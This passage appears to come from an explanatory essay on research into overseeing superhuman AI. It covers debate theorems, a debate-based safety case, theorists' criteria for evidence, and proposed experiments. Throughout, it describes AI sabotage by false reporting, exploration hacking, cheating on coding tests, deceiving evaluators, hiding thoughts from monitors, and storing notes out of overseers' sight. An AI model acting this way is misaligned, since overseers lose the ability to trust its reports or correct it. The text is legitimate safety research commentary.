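| The arguments are stable | Change the probabilities of subclaims on subjects that experts know, and record how often the conclusion changes | Whether arguments that no expert can follow are as stable |
| The prover can answer its own subclaims | Ask the subclaims separately and mark the answers | Whether this holds where nobody has an answer key |
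| People judge the final small questions correctly | Compare their verdicts with those of experts or with later evidence | Mistakes that all the experts share |
| Neither debater could do better with more training | Keep the prover fixed, train the estimator further, and see whether the prover's reward falls | Good strategies that the models avoid trying |

The third assumption is the errors premise again. In the theorem, the "correct" answer is whatever follows from human judgement of the smallest questions. If the last question in a debate is whether a painted bolt is sound, and inspectors always judge painted bolts sound, the rules reward a human simulator. Debate could still help by narrowing the disagreement to questions on which people seldom make such mistakes, and researchers can measure how often people make them.

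It is harder to settle whether training will find a good enough estimator. The proof constructs one with a procedure that repeatedly uses the correct answers, which nobody could do in practice. It therefore shows that the estimator exists, but developers would have to rely on ordinary training to produce something similar.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded, because the reward falls below a known level if it hasn't. This check would be useful because it needs no answer key. But a weak estimator would let a dishonest prover earn a high reward, so developers would first need evidence that the estimator was strong.

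### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out how theorems and experiments could be combined in a safety case, a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their case concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

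One copy of the AI gives advice and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then send back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the AI close to the best possible play in the debate game.
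2. An AI that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share small.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorem supports the second claim, but the first again depends on the cooperation premise. An AI that wanted to keep people from learning a good counterargument could avoid using it in training, so that training never rewarded it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues would like evidence that the AI is not passing up rewards in this way, so that they don't have to define scheming or detect it directly. They don't yet know how to get this evidence. One of their ideas is to train the estimator further against a fixed prover, as in the table, but that would not help if the estimator was holding back too.

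They do not think anyone could make a strong case along these lines at present. Their sketch is useful mainly because it turns a general doubt about superhuman AI into specific missing pieces of evidence that different people can work on. It also allows for other kinds of argument, such as tests with planted flaws, so a mistake in one need not defeat the whole case if the others are independent of it.

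According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases for AI have moved away from practice in the industries that inspired them. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have tended to write theirs to justify releasing a model that already exists. A developer who started from Buhl and colleagues' four claims before training would have more chance to change the design if one of those claims looked doubtful.

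The fourth claim also limits what the AI can work on. A wrong answer about how to store data efficiently does little harm, and continued training can correct the tendency that produced it. But developers would need a stronger guarantee than a small average error if they asked the same AI whether their next model was scheming, which is the task that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

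## Which results would change theorists' minds

Buhl and colleagues could list the evidence missing from their safety case because they had written down the claims it depended on. Theorists have rarely been so specific about what would persuade them, and much of what they have said is in comments on other people's work. The fullest record is from March 2021, when Yudkowsky and Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of Cotra's sandwiching proposal.

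### The comments on Cotra's draft

Cotra had written that most researchers at MIRI probably considered work like hers very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky objected and endorsed a new description of his view as "cautious relative optimism" about something in this area, compared with other alignment research outside MIRI. He said that if a proposal as good as the Reddit summary experiment had trouble getting funding, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it. He also agreed that researchers should try to encounter serious failures first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. But he didn't expect anyone to find, in time, a single method that works at every capability level.

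Yudkowsky's optimism depended on the kind of work. Cotra's example was getting GPT-3 to give the best health advice it can. Researchers could do this by rewarding good answers, without learning where the model stored its medical knowledge or why it used it. Yudkowsky thought everyone would die if a superhuman AI were still that opaque, so a better score on health questions would probably not have impressed him much. He was more hopeful about work that found the medical knowledge inside the model and got the model to apply it.

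Cotra was interested in examining models' internal workings but doubted that this would scale, because researchers need to understand the concepts they find and a superhuman model may use concepts that nobody has. Yudkowsky argued that looking inside might provide warnings for longer than watching behaviour would. He expected a model to be able to mislead people through its behaviour before it could hide its thoughts from the tools, because the tools might also detect its intention to hide them. He did not consider this a solution, since developers in a race might ignore the warnings.

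Hubinger wanted models that tell people everything the models know. He worried that researchers building a good health adviser would spend most of their time on medical details and product engineering. He thought researchers working directly on truthful answers could try many techniques quickly and would learn more about alignment.

Cotra replied that a call for honest models would attract routine work on errors that people can already notice. She wanted researchers to choose tasks where the model could do better than its overseers. Hubinger said he had not considered this and was more convinced by her proposal. He still worried about wasted engineering, but both thought the Reddit experiment was a good example of what they wanted. Her argument had changed his mind without any new results.

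### A test with people who are easy to fool

Yudkowsky also described an experiment he would find interesting, on a problem he considered separate from understanding what a model is thinking. A system that searches hard for answers people approve of may find answers that fool them. The experiment would test whether researchers can prevent this when the people judging the answers are easy to fool, with harder-to-fool people checking the result.

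For example, people with no financial training could choose between investment plans written by a model, and training would reward the plans they chose. Accountants would check the plans for hidden fees. The oversight method would fail if hidden fees became more common during training, and pass if they stayed rare even though the people choosing could not have spotted them.

Yudkowsky attached three conditions:

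- The system must be too weak to fool the accountants, or their verdict means nothing.
- Researchers must not try too many times. If they keep adjusting the method until the accountants are satisfied, they are selecting for whatever satisfies accountants.
- The system must not anticipate the check. If it expects accountants to read the plans, it may leave out the hidden fees for that reason alone.

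Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to fool hurried judges, though Chandna and colleagues' criticism limits what the result implies about ordinary training. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study comes closer to passing, because debate kept a model's accuracy from falling while a weaker judge supplied the reward. But the judge was another language model, and the subject was mathematics.

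The third condition has become harder to meet since 2021. Frontier models can often recognise tests, and their pretraining data probably includes descriptions of sandwiching experiments. Researchers could use an older model, but the result would be less informative about newer ones.

### Predicting a model before anyone runs it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked his colleague Nate Soares which alignment results would impress him. Soares wanted to see a specific and comprehensive understanding of models. Researchers could demonstrate it by precisely predicting the capabilities and quirks of the next generation of models before running them.

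Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a team predicts a new model's behaviour, because most of that behaviour resembles the old model's. Suppose researchers list 200 specific behaviours, and 30 of them change in the next model. A forecaster who always predicts "no change" is right about 170, or 85%. A team that studies the old model predicts 25 changes, of which 18 happen. The team is right about 181 behaviours, or 90.5%, which is only slightly better, but it foresaw 60% of the changes and the forecaster foresaw none. A good test would score the changes separately and have the team commit to its predictions before training began.

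According to Bensinger's paraphrase of Soares, nobody has been able to predict models' specific capabilities or the specific ways people will get around their safety training, and nobody has learned from a model how to write by hand a better program for something programmers could not already do. There have been small successes, such as Neel Nanda's discovery of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2). If nobody had known that method of adding, people could have learned it from the network. Soares expects that larger models also follow principles that people could learn. He compares this to flight, where engineers who understood the principles could build machines that carry more than any bird without knowing everything about birds.

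He would also be impressed by a simple theory of "aimable cognition", roughly an account of how to point a mind at a chosen goal, though he mostly doesn't expect there to be time for one. He has reservations about his own criterion too, because a detailed understanding of models might help developers make them more capable before it helped make them safer. He also expects much of the work on models' internals to fall far short of the understanding he has in mind.

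People much less pessimistic than Soares also want better predictions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that people may one day have to align a model without being able to check whether they succeeded, and would then need to predict its behavior from its training. He expects the best evidence to come from testing the training setup beforehand on model organisms, where researchers know what flaw to look for. The open questions Burns and colleagues list include whether researchers can estimate a model's errors without any labels, and whether scaling laws can predict those errors across many orders of magnitude.

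Predictions are easier to compare than interpretations made after the results are in. In the 2024 argument about copied errors, both sides read the same published graphs as support for their view. If each side had drawn the curve it expected beforehand, at least one would have had to explain why the results differed from its prediction.

### Why failures count for more than successes

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a good dictator. They let him play dictator of a small town, where the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Good behavior there would be weak evidence of how he would act with an army, but if he abused even his pretend powers, nobody should give him real ones.

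Suppose an empiricist and a theorist both give an oversight method a 30% chance of working on superhuman models. Both think a method that would work has a 99% chance of passing an easy laboratory test. The empiricist thinks 40% of the methods that would fail on superhuman models would also pass the test, while the theorist thinks 90% would. If the method passes, the empiricist should raise the estimate from 30% to about 51%, and the theorist should raise it to about 32%.

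| | Chance that the method works, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Empiricist | 51% | 1% |
| Theorist | 32% | 4% |

If a method fails a laboratory test, the empiricist and the theorist both become nearly certain that it won't work. A pass persuades the empiricist but hardly affects the theorist, who expected the method to pass whether or not it works. More passes of the same kind won't help much if they all depend on the same doubtful premise. The theorist needs a reason to believe that a bad method would have failed the test. Evidence for the five premises would provide one, as would an understanding good enough for Soares.

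Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics to show that a long record of success guarantees little. The theory made excellent predictions for centuries but breaks down near the speed of light. Before that became clear, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight mismatch between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists could point to extensive evidence for Newton's theory, but a regulator would still have been right to refuse the offer because of the mismatch in Mercury's orbit.

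In oversight research, a theorist with this view would give great weight to exceptions. The confidence loss worked well on most of the language tasks, but on one set of yes/no questions it left the strong model performing worse than its supervisor. An engineer might plan to fix that case later, while a theorist might think nobody should rely on the method until someone could say in advance where it would fail.

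The comparison is less helpful as a rule for when to act. Every theory has unexplained anomalies, so a regulator who refused approval whenever one existed would never approve anything. Refusing the alien bargain looks reasonable because failure would be fatal and waiting would do no harm. Whether the same is true of AI is a separate dispute that no oversight experiment can settle.

Failures don't always count against a method. The 99% in the calculation rests on the assumption that the laboratory is easier than the real case in every way that matters. Some experiments use supervisors barely better than guessing, which would be an unfair test of a method meant for competent people. Others fail for ordinary reasons. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried their agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found almost no gain, they suspected that they had done a poor job of asking the model for its opinions.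 A failure is strong evidence against a method only if researchers have seriously tried to get it working.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider tricking a weak AI into believing that it could take over, then training it not to try. They object that an AI weak enough to fall for fake weapons differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it. Their objection applies to any experiment, because applying the results to a more capable AI always requires an untested theory of how minds change as they grow more capable.

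One reply, from a debate between Christiano and a sceptic, is to test the weak points. If a method works only as long as a model can't tell an artificial scenario from real use, researchers can measure whether the model can tell them apart. They can also look for methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. The sceptic still expected problems once models left the laboratory. For example, a model that can keep notes on the internet might store information there, where tools that read its weights would never find it.

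### Experiments that bear on the premises

Each of these five experiments would test one of the premises used to extend laboratory results to superhuman models. The table gives the conclusion each side could reasonably draw.

| Experiment | Premise | If the method succeeds | If it fails | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children or lay people label the data instead of a small model | Errors | Empiricists: small models are fair substitutes for people. Theorists: the strong model may have read corrections of these mistakes | Both: small models understate the problem of copying | Proposed by Burns and colleagues, who did not run it |
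| The strong model studies a great deal of its supervisor's output before training on its labels | Errors | Empiricists: a model can outdo a supervisor it knows well. Theorists: it may still predict small models less well than people | Both: plain training on human labels may give only human-level answers | Crude versions, such as putting the supervisor's answer in the question |
| Developers keep a subject out of pretraining, and newcomers to it oversee the model | Knowledge | Empiricists: overseers can draw out what no one demonstrated. Theorists: people could still recognise these answers | Both: earlier successes depended on leakage | A small version with images; not the string theory test |
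| The overseer stays the same while the model improves | Gap | Accuracy rises. Empiricists: the trend may continue. Theorists: a threshold may lie ahead | Accuracy falls. Both: the method needs small steps, if it works at all | Often, mostly with model overseers and with mixed results |
| One team plants a flaw, and another looks for it without knowing what it is | Cooperation | Empiricists: the method finds hidden goals. Theorists: a natural schemer may hide better | Both: the method misses even flaws that people can make | Yes, but success on one flaw has not always carried over to another |

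No experiment on the list fully tests the premise about tasks, because each one needs an answer that somebody can check. Experiments that use formal proofs, or problems that people solve only after the test, come closest.

A harder version of the experiment with lay people would be more persuasive. One writer on automated alignment research doubts that AI assistance could help the average worker on a paid-task website evaluate new string theory research. If such workers agreed with string theorists about which papers were sound, without simply deferring to the assistant, alignment theorists would have to explain how people had overseen work far beyond their own abilities. The version with children is easier to run but would leave more room for doubt.

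In the experiment where the strong model studies its supervisor, success would mean little if the extra training had not worked, so researchers would first have to measure how well the strong model could predict its supervisor's mistakes. They would also need a comparison model trained on an equal amount of text from another small model, to show that any drop in performance came from knowing the supervisor and not from reading poor writing.

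Accuracy could also level off as the model improves, which would be harder to interpret. The overseer would have stopped drawing out the model's new abilities, but training would not yet be making things worse. A commenter in the 2024 argument expected careful training on human judgements to end this way. They were more worried that developers might then train on outcomes, such as whether a business made money, which might keep raising performance while occasionally producing extremely bad behaviour.

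The same commenter proposed an experiment to test whether accuracy can fall as models get larger. Researchers would train models of several sizes on video games with exploitable bugs, then fine-tune them on a new game that also has one. If exploiting the bug earned more than playing properly, the commenter expected larger models to play worse, even if researchers stopped training at the best moment. The commenter thought the same might happen with some models built to perform badly on purpose.

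Planted flaws can provide evidence even before anyone looks for them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that researchers learn from how hard it is to make a model misbehave. If it is easy, similar behaviour may be common in ordinary use. Hubinger thinks the most important flaw to study would come from training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training could reward a model for gathering money and influence, and might teach it to feign good behaviour to protect its goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He thinks researchers can probably now study it in model organisms, although developers have done little training of this kind so far.

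### What would move empiricists, and who has moved

Burns and colleagues don't claim to know what would convince them that they had solved the problem. They expect to need experiments closer to the real case, methods that scale, and an understanding of when and why the methods work. If third graders acted as the supervisors and the results were very different, that would count against their experiments.

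In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI study who now works at Anthropic, recalls growing nervous in 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and deceived people in evaluations. He wrote colleagues a worried memo, which he now says "didn't age well". Automated audits made him less worried. In these audits, one model sets up situations that might tempt another to misbehave, such as a threat of shutdown, and a third judges what happens. Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour.

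By early 2026, he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. But he wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could understand what models produced. By the same reasoning, audits that got worse with each new model, or simple fixes that stopped working, ought to make him less optimistic. His post came before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

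Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar trend, in which more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but says the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. The blog's author considers monitoring imperfect but useful, and so thinks the gap between apparent and actual alignment is limited. A critic objected that companies train away whatever misbehaviour they can observe, so their models will look better over time even if they are not becoming more aligned. Audits that developers never use in training would test this objection better than the published trend does.

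Hubinger has also lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5% now. He did so because larger models trained to predict text have continued to behave as predictors and not as agents with goals. He had already considered this the least likely danger. He thinks researchers have not really met the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people, and that they have little evidence to rule out that it is as hard as the Apollo programme. One reader disagreed, arguing that today's models already show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation.

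Some results have made people more worried. One safety researcher compared current models with earlier expectations and wrote that they had been wrong to think misalignment would be easy to train away. The researcher had also expected more convincing model organisms of scheming by now, but was unsure how much to conclude from their absence, which might be due to how little effort people had put into building them.

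These changes of view concern models whose work people can still check. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on harder, fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of its oversight research to them. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents must learn to do such tasks reliably before people can trust them with alignment research. Leike thinks agents might manage without this if they work on problems scored by a metric such as PGR and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

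He doesn't know why the fuzzy tasks were so difficult. His best guess is that the ones with labels don't benefit from reasoning, so the oversight methods had nothing to improve. If that is right, the disappointing results were partly due to the test, and neither side can learn much from them until researchers find fuzzy tasks where reasoning helps and experts can still grade the answers.
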